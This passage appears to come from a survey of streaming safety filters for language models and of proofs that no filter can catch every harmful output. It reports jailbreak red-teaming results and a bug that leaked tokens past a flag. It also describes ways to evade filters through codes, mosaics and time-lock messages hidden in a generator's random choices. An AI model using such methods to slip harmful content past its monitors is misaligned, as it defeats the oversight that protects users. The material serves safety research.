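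The checks need not slow the answer much. Yu and colleagues simulated answers of 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks. Each check took 36 milliseconds, so pausing the generator for every check added 576 milliseconds. When the classifier checked one chunk while the generator wrote the next, only the last check caused a delay, and the total fell to 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, chunks took less time to write than to check, and the delay rose to about 103 milliseconds. Stopping early also avoids generating the rest of a harmful answer, which averaged between 64 and 451 tokens depending on the benchmark.

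### The streaming content monitor

Li and colleagues trained a classifier called the streaming content monitor (SCM) to score every token. This required a label for every token, but it is often unclear which words make a sentence harmful. They tried asking a capable language model to pick out the harmful words, and they tried comparing the probabilities that safety-trained and uncensored versions of a model gave each word, but neither method worked well enough.

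They settled on a cruder method, in which a language model labelled each sentence and a program then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful and all other words as harmless. In "Everyone of that faith should leave our town", "town" would count as harmful. The finished dataset has about 29,000 prompts with responses.

SCM is a version of Qwen2.5, an open language model, with two scorers in place of its usual output. One scores each token, and the other scores the whole answer once it reaches the last token. Training penalises the errors of both scorers and adds a penalty when they disagree:

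−ln(1 − w + w × t),

where w is the whole-answer score and t is the highest token score. If the whole answer scores 0.9 but no token scores above 0.2, the penalty is −ln 0.28, or about 1.27. If the highest token score rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. The purpose is to make the token scores reflect where an answer is heading. Li and colleagues remove the whole-answer scorer after training, because a streaming filter never has the whole answer.

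SCM stops the generator once it has scored k tokens as harmful. Raising k from 1 to 10 increases the share of stopped answers that are harmful from about 84% to 98%, but it also increases the share of harmful answers that SCM misses from about 1% to 9%. The researchers chose the best k for each model using separate validation data. The table compares SCM with whole-answer classifiers of the same size, trained on the same data.

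| Classifier | Miss rate, 1.5 billion parameters | False-alarm rate | Miss rate, 7 billion parameters | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer classifier on finished answers | 1.7% | 1.9% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Whole-answer classifier on growing fragments | 1.3% | 20.8% | 1.6% | 36.8% |
| SCM | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 2.3% |

SCM was nearly as accurate as the smaller whole-answer classifier, even though it had processed only 18% of a harmful answer on average when it stopped the generator. It also outperformed the larger whole-answer classifier, but that classifier is a weak baseline because it did worse than the smaller one.

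The test data also made early detection easier. Li and colleagues removed harmful answers that contained no harmful sentence and harmless answers that contained at least one. By their counts, this removed 9% of the harmful answers and 45% of the harmless ones. The removed answers could easily have included some that quote a stereotype to refute it, which a streaming filter is likely to stop by mistake.

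SCM also receives the user's prompt, which in this dataset helps predict whether the answer is harmful. About 99% of the harmful answers respond to a harmful prompt, compared with 37% of the harmless ones. Many of the harmless answers to harmful prompts are presumably refusals, which are usually recognisable from their first few words. SCM could therefore stop many harmful answers by detecting that the prompt is harmful and the answer does not begin with a refusal. That would still be useful, but it would not help with harmful answers to harmless prompts, of which the dataset has only 160.

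Later work has tried to avoid token labels. *NExT-Guard* (2026) calls them expensive and subjective, because whether a word is harmful can depend on text far away from it. *Kelp* (2025) notes that classifiers like SCM learn from public datasets instead of the output of the model they will monitor. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba and Wataoka (2026) sample several continuations of each partial answer and train a classifier to predict how harmful they are on average. Its F1 on partial answers was 81.9, compared with 80.4 for the strict mode of Qwen3Guard's streaming version.

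Even when a classifier perfectly predicts the chance that a fragment will become harmful, it is hard to decide whether to stop generation. If 30% of the likely continuations are harmful, stopping there blocks seven harmless answers for every three harmful ones. Stopping does less damage if the system can try again from the same point, since most of the new continuations will be harmless.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

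The best-documented streaming filters built for a public service come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They target detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not toxicity. Stopping a response late is a bigger problem for toxicity filters, because an insult does its harm once the user has read it, while the first tenth of a set of technical instructions may be of little use.

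*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and language models use it to generate training examples. One classifier scores the user's prompt. At every token, another scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, using only the answer so far. The system stops the answer as soon as this score passes a threshold.

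Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets harmful answers to most questions in a field. The testers had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give, but nine contained such answers to more than six.

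The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website, which made it far too strict for ordinary use. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations in a sample of 5,000). It cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86% to under 5%, but added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The testing also exposed an error outside the classifiers. For a time, users could receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. In the 200-token example above, that would have been enough to show the rest of the answer.

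Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* says a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first-generation classifiers. Sharma and colleagues report that theirs found none, so the two accounts may describe different programmes or use different standards of success.

### A cheap first check and an expensive second one

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare the earlier design with three successors. They count a serious failure when an attack gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They set the earlier design's compute use at 100.

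| System | Computing cost | Serious failures per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last two systems are cascades. In the first, a small classifier scores every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one, which decides whether to refuse. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, so it accounts for 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10), or 77%, of the total compute.

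The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. Anthropic estimates that this would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

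A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, so the operator can set a low threshold there. Harmful text that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If each stage missed 5% of the harmful text it received, the cascade would miss 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Averaging the two scores helps only with text that reaches the second stage, but in Cunningham and colleagues' data the average still worked better than either score alone. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, which suggests that the probe's and classifier's errors overlapped less.

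Training the probe raised the problem of misleading openings again. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening, but only one of them turns harmful later. If the training label for the whole answer applies to every token, the probe learns to give the shared opening a score of 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by

e^(z) / Σ e^(z),

where z is the probe's score on the log-odds scale, and the sum covers all the tokens in the answer. If three positions have scores of −3, −3 and 3, their weights are about 0.002, 0.002 and 0.995. The harmless opening of a harmful answer then counts for almost nothing, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer counts heavily. They also average the scores over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag.

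Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about a third. These rates are shares of all traffic, not of harmless traffic, although the two should be close if few users ask about such weapons. The final system's rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment, a trial in which the filter ran on real traffic alongside the live service.

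The failure rates are based on very few cases. Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries to the earlier design and two in 226,000 queries to the classifier that scores prompt and answer together. Even if the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the second would occur about a quarter of the time. The final system had one serious failure in 198,000 queries and an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, and that failure took 30 hours to find. Persistent experts got some harmful answers past every version.

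### Judging an answer together with its question

The answer "Yes, nearly all of them" is harmless if the question was whether swans are white, but hateful if the question was whether the followers of some religion are criminals. A classifier that scores only the answer gives it the same score in both cases. Regenerating the answer doesn't help, because the classifier can pass the same short answer every time.

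Classifiers also commonly flag harmless text. A slur in an answer, for example, may be the word a user asked to have explained. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, scoring the prompt and answer together lowered the failure rate and cut the share of traffic refused from 0.073% to 0.038%. The two systems protected different Claude models, though the researchers don't think this affected the comparison much.

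The combined classifier took 50% more compute to run than the separate ones because it used a larger model to score the answers. It can process the prompt once and reuse the stored results for each check as the answer grows. The cascades saved more compute than the larger model added.

A classifier that sees the user's question as context may reject a sensible answer because the question sounded dangerous. Earlier sections showed that most answers to harmful prompts are safe, and that rewording a user's request can change a guard's verdict on the same action. *FreoStream* (2026) reports that streaming guards often block sensitive but harmless text because they haven't yet seen the words that would make its meaning clear. In a system that regenerates, every draft answers the same question, so if that question makes the classifier too strict or too lenient, the error affects all the drafts.

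### Stopping, starting again and going back a little

Once a streaming classifier flags an answer, the system can stop, start the answer over, or return to the last accepted sentence and continue differently. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, its service stops and sends a refusal notice, sometimes after part of the answer has arrived. Anthropic says that sending the same request to the same model usually brings another refusal, and recommends trying a different model.

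Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial answer, but their software may already have displayed it. Anthropic also charges for the prompt and the text produced before the stop. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, documents two ways to retry with another Claude model, which can either start the answer over or continue from the partial text.

Regenerating only the rejected sentence takes fewer tokens than restarting the answer. Suppose an answer needs ten sentences of 20 tokens, and the filter rejects each new sentence with an independent probability of 10%. The first method takes 222 tokens on average, and the second takes 374. With a single check at the end that rejects any answer containing a sentence the filter would reject, the average is 574. Regenerating one sentence also suits a streaming display, because the user sees only a pause instead of watching the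 answer disappear.

It can be much less safe, however, if the accepted opening makes a harmful ending likely. Suppose 5% of openings are bad, though none contains anything harmful enough to flag. The ending is harmful 90% of the time after a bad opening and 1% of the time after a good one. Suppose also that the classifier misses 10% of harmful endings and rejects 2% of harmless ones.

| After a rejection | Refusals | Users who see harmful text |
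|---|---|---|
| Stop | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Start again until an answer passes | 0% | 0.6% |
| Keep the opening and try again until an ending passes | 0% | 2.5% |

When the generator starts again from scratch, it has a 95% chance of a good opening each time. If it keeps the opening instead, the 5% of openings that are bad act as hard prompts, and repeated tries eventually produce a harmful ending that the classifier misses. *SafeSpec*, which returns to a point before the text went wrong, avoids this only if it goes back far enough. In this example, a single rejected ending raises the probability that the opening was bad from 5% to 60%, so the system should discard the opening as well.

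## Whether any filter could catch every harmful output

Every filter described so far has let some harmful text through, though better training would catch more of it. A filter could catch all of it by blocking every output, so several researchers have asked whether a filter can be complete, meaning that it blocks every harmful output, and still pass the harmless ones. Three groups have proved that this is impossible under certain assumptions, which fit computer code and encrypted messages much better than they fit insults.

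### Programs that no filter can fully judge

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic rules, which concern a text's form, from semantic rules, which concern its meaning, such as "does not demean anyone." A simple program can enforce the syntactic rule "contains none of the words on this list" without error.

The first argument concerns outputs that are computer programs. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single procedure can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to any question about a program's behaviour, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

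No filter can always tell whether a program will delete a user's files. For any program A, we can write a program B that simulates A and deletes the files if the simulation ends. B is harmful exactly when A stops, so a filter that could always tell would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't strictly apply to real systems, whose outputs and memory are finite. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show that if a generator can produce every possible text, an error-free filter exists if and only if the rule it enforces is decidable. For an undecidable rule, every filter is wrong about infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks all the forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. If a filter gives random verdicts, there is still some text on which it is wrong at least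 half the time.

If outputs have a maximum length, however, there are only finitely many of them, and a list of the correct verdict for each one would be an error-free filter. The theorem provides no method for compiling that list.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) traces the problem to agents, which combine a language model with tools and outside memory. A single pass through the model alone is a bounded computation, so a chatbot that only displays text meets the conditions of these proofs less closely than an agent that writes and runs programs.

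### Answers in a code

Glukhov and colleagues' next result does cover outputs of limited length. Here a code is any reversible rule that turns each text into another text. They assume that the generator can apply any code the user describes, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can decode it. They conclude that if the filter cannot determine which codes the recipient has, it must forbid either everything or nothing.

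Some code turns a forbidden text, such as a threat, into a permitted one, such as a weather forecast. The recipient might have that code, so a filter that catches every harmful output has to block the forecast too. The same argument applies to every other text, so the filter would have to block all text.

This very strict standard requires the filter to catch harmful messages hidden in any code that anyone could have. If the code is a table that pairs a given forecast with a given threat, whoever holds the table already has the threat. A general-purpose cipher doesn't contain the threat, but its output usually looks like gibberish, which a filter can reject. Glukhov and colleagues also say that the strict result does not cover filters that examine the user's request together with the answer.

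Amer and colleagues explain that their error-free filter for bounded outputs doesn't contradict this result because it blocks a fixed list of forbidden texts, while Glukhov and colleagues' rule depends on what the recipient can decode.

### Harm spread over several harmless answers

A user can also ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into a harmful whole. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic. The filter checks each piece without the others, and the user may have obtained some of them from another account or model.

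Texts that are harmless individually can be harmful together. One message that mentions a woman's new car is harmless, but thirty messages from a stranger, each describing something she did that day, are frightening. A leaflet that lists only crimes by members of one ethnic group is propaganda, even if each report in it is true and harmless alone. A filter that judges one text at a time could catch every text that is harmful alone and still pass all of these messages and reports.

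In theory, a system that can give only two different answers can convey any text through a long enough series of yes-or-no questions. At eight answers per character, a 500-character message would take 4,000 questions. Glukhov and colleagues point out that mosaics also require the user to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. Someone who gets the letters of the alphabet from a chatbot and arranges them into a threat has learned nothing from the chatbot. This requirement matters more for technical instructions than for abuse, since people who want to insult someone usually already know what to say.

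### Text that takes too long to judge

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study harm that a filter could detect in principle but not in the time it has. They call two kinds of text computationally indistinguishable if no program that runs within a given time limit can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing.

Their proofs use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working at once. In the standard version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. As far as cryptographers know, the solver has to do all t squarings in order unless they know the prime factors of n. The puzzle's maker chose those factors and can use them to take a shortcut.

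For example, let n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, and gets 16. The maker knows that the remainders of the powers of 2 when divided by 77 repeat after (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps. The exponent needed is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use an n so large that nobody else can find its factors.

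Ball and colleagues prove one theorem about filters on prompts and another about filters on outputs. The prompt theorem shows that if the filter runs much faster than the generator, then for some generators an attacker can write harmful prompts that the filter cannot distinguish from ordinary ones. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes this difference in speed as normal, because filters have to decide quickly and can't simulate long chains of reasoning.

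The output theorem applies to filters that may have more computing time than the generator, but less than they would need to determine whether the text is harmful. Under the theorem, for every language model there is a second model whose outputs are harmful by some measure, but no filter within that time limit can distinguish them from the first model's outputs.

The proof relies on the random numbers a generator uses to choose its words. If a locked message that looks random replaces those numbers, the resulting text reads like any other text from the model. Someone with enough time can recover the message, but the filter doesn't have that time. Unlike a cipher, this method produces no gibberish, and the generator and the reader don't need to share a secret.

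The result depends on the unproved but widely accepted assumption that time-lock puzzles exist, and on a model and a measure of harm chosen for the proof. In the formal version, the time needed to evaluate the harm can grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Ball and colleagues note that an easier puzzle would also work, but the theorem would then apply only to correspondingly faster filters.

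They defend using an artificial model by arguing that an outside filter should work for any model, so a single counterexample disproves a general guarantee. That is a fair reply to anyone who offers such a guarantee, but it doesn't show that filters must fail often on the models people use. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), systems with such filters "can never be completely safe". The theorems support this only if "completely safe" means protected against every attack on every possible model.

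The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds a test in which most answers to known jailbreak prompts got past two guard models. Those answers contained no hidden puzzles, so the test shows ordinary classifier errors rather than the effect in the output theorem.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the generator's internals. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) similarly objects that separate guard models get no information about the generator's internal activity. Anthropic's probe, described earlier, uses that information, and the theorems about outside filters don't cover it. But the theorems don't show that such a probe would catch every harmful output either. In *Position* (2024), a revised version of their paper, Glukhov and colleagues argue that internal activity is at best an indirect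 sign of whether a text is harmful, so errors would remain.

### How far the proofs apply to abuse

Ball and colleagues concede that output filters are "trivial to construct" when it is easy to determine whether an output is harmful. Abuse nearly meets that condition, because an insult hurts only if its reader understands it, and ordinary readers do so in seconds without solving a puzzle. A threat hidden behind a puzzle in a weather forecast would not frighten anyone reading the forecast. A user could solve the puzzle and send the threat to someone else, but writing one from scratch would be quicker.

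This rules out most of what the proofs rely on, but it doesn't make a toxicity filter easy to build. People recognise a veiled stereotype quickly because they have spent years learning about their society, and nobody has fully reproduced that ability in a classifier. The high miss rates for implicit hate are therefore evidence of difficult engineering, not of a mathematical barrier.

Slang is the closest everyday equivalent of Glukhov and colleagues' unknown code. Members of an online group may start using an ordinary word as a slur, and a classifier trained before that change will treat it as harmless. But the word can't hurt its targets until they learn what it means, and the filter's developers can learn it too. A word used only to stir up hatred within the group can stay hidden longer.

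Amer and colleagues also consider texts that cause harm through what the recipient does next. Their proof applies to a recipient who can carry out any program exactly as written, with unlimited time and memory. No person can do that, and Amer and colleagues state that the result is "not a theorem about persuasion".

Missing context limits a filter even when no cryptography is involved. "They should go back where they came from" may refer to immigrants or to lost parcels. Suppose a share s of the sentence's uses are harmful. A filter that receives only the sentence must be wrong in at least a share s or 1 − s of them, whichever is smaller. If s is 20%, always passing the sentence misses every harmful use, and always blocking it causes false alarms in the other 80%. More computing power can't reduce this minimum error rate, though giving the filter the rest of the conversation might.

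When readers disagree about which texts are harmful, there is no settled set of harmful texts for a filter to catch. The theorems assume such a set exists, and Amer and colleagues note that it exists only once someone has specified the rule for what counts as harmful. Even a filter that perfectly enforced a majority vote among raters would let through texts that a large minority found hateful.

The output theorem is more relevant to harm that appears only when someone acts on a text. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of client. The plan contains no insults, and the discrimination may become apparent only after the company follows it. A toxicity classifier isn't designed to catch this, but a guard model with a broader policy might be expected to.

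### A useful filter need not be complete

A filter can misjudge infinitely many texts and still almost never make a mistake in use, because those texts may be ones that nobody ever writes. Amer and colleagues prove that for any fixed stream of outputs and any error rate δ above zero, some filter blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks a permitted one with probability below δ. The filter uses a finite list of texts that together account for more than 1 − δ of the stream. It passes the permitted texts on the list and blocks everything else.

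Nobody could write such a list for an ordinary chatbot. DeepMind's unfiltered model had an average loss of about 2.4 per token on web text. At that rate, a typical 20-token continuation has a probability of about e^(−48), so the list would need around 10²¹ entries, each judged correctly. A short list of approved replies is feasible for a talking toy or a customer-service menu. Glukhov and colleagues discuss restricting outputs this way and acknowledge that it makes the model less useful.

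The revised paper is more cautious about undecidability than the original. It says that although some texts are provably impossible to verify, attackers may not be able to find them reliably, so insisting on verification may be "overly conservative". It treats coded answers and mosaics as more serious because attackers can use them deliberately. It recommends methods from computer security, such as limiting which data and tools untrusted users can reach. These methods would do more to protect a system that handles private files than to stop a chatbot from insulting someone.

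A low average error rate is little comfort if some users are looking for the errors, as Redwood's contractors did. Amer and colleagues put a lower limit on the expected cost per use:

α × σ × λ,

where α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is the probability that an attacker gets a forbidden text past the filter, and λ is the least harm such a text does. If 1 use in 1,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed and each success costs at least 100 units, the expected cost is at least 0.05 units per use, even if the filter never makes a mistake with anyone else. The limit applies to decidable rules as well.

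Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that rules for such systems state a tolerated error rate, the kind of use it covers and the kind of attacker it assumes, instead of requiring that a forbidden output never appear. They also want operators to account for the harm of wrongly blocking text, which may include warnings or criticism of the rule itself. For instance, a toxicity filter that rejects every text containing a slur would also reject a victim's account of being called one.
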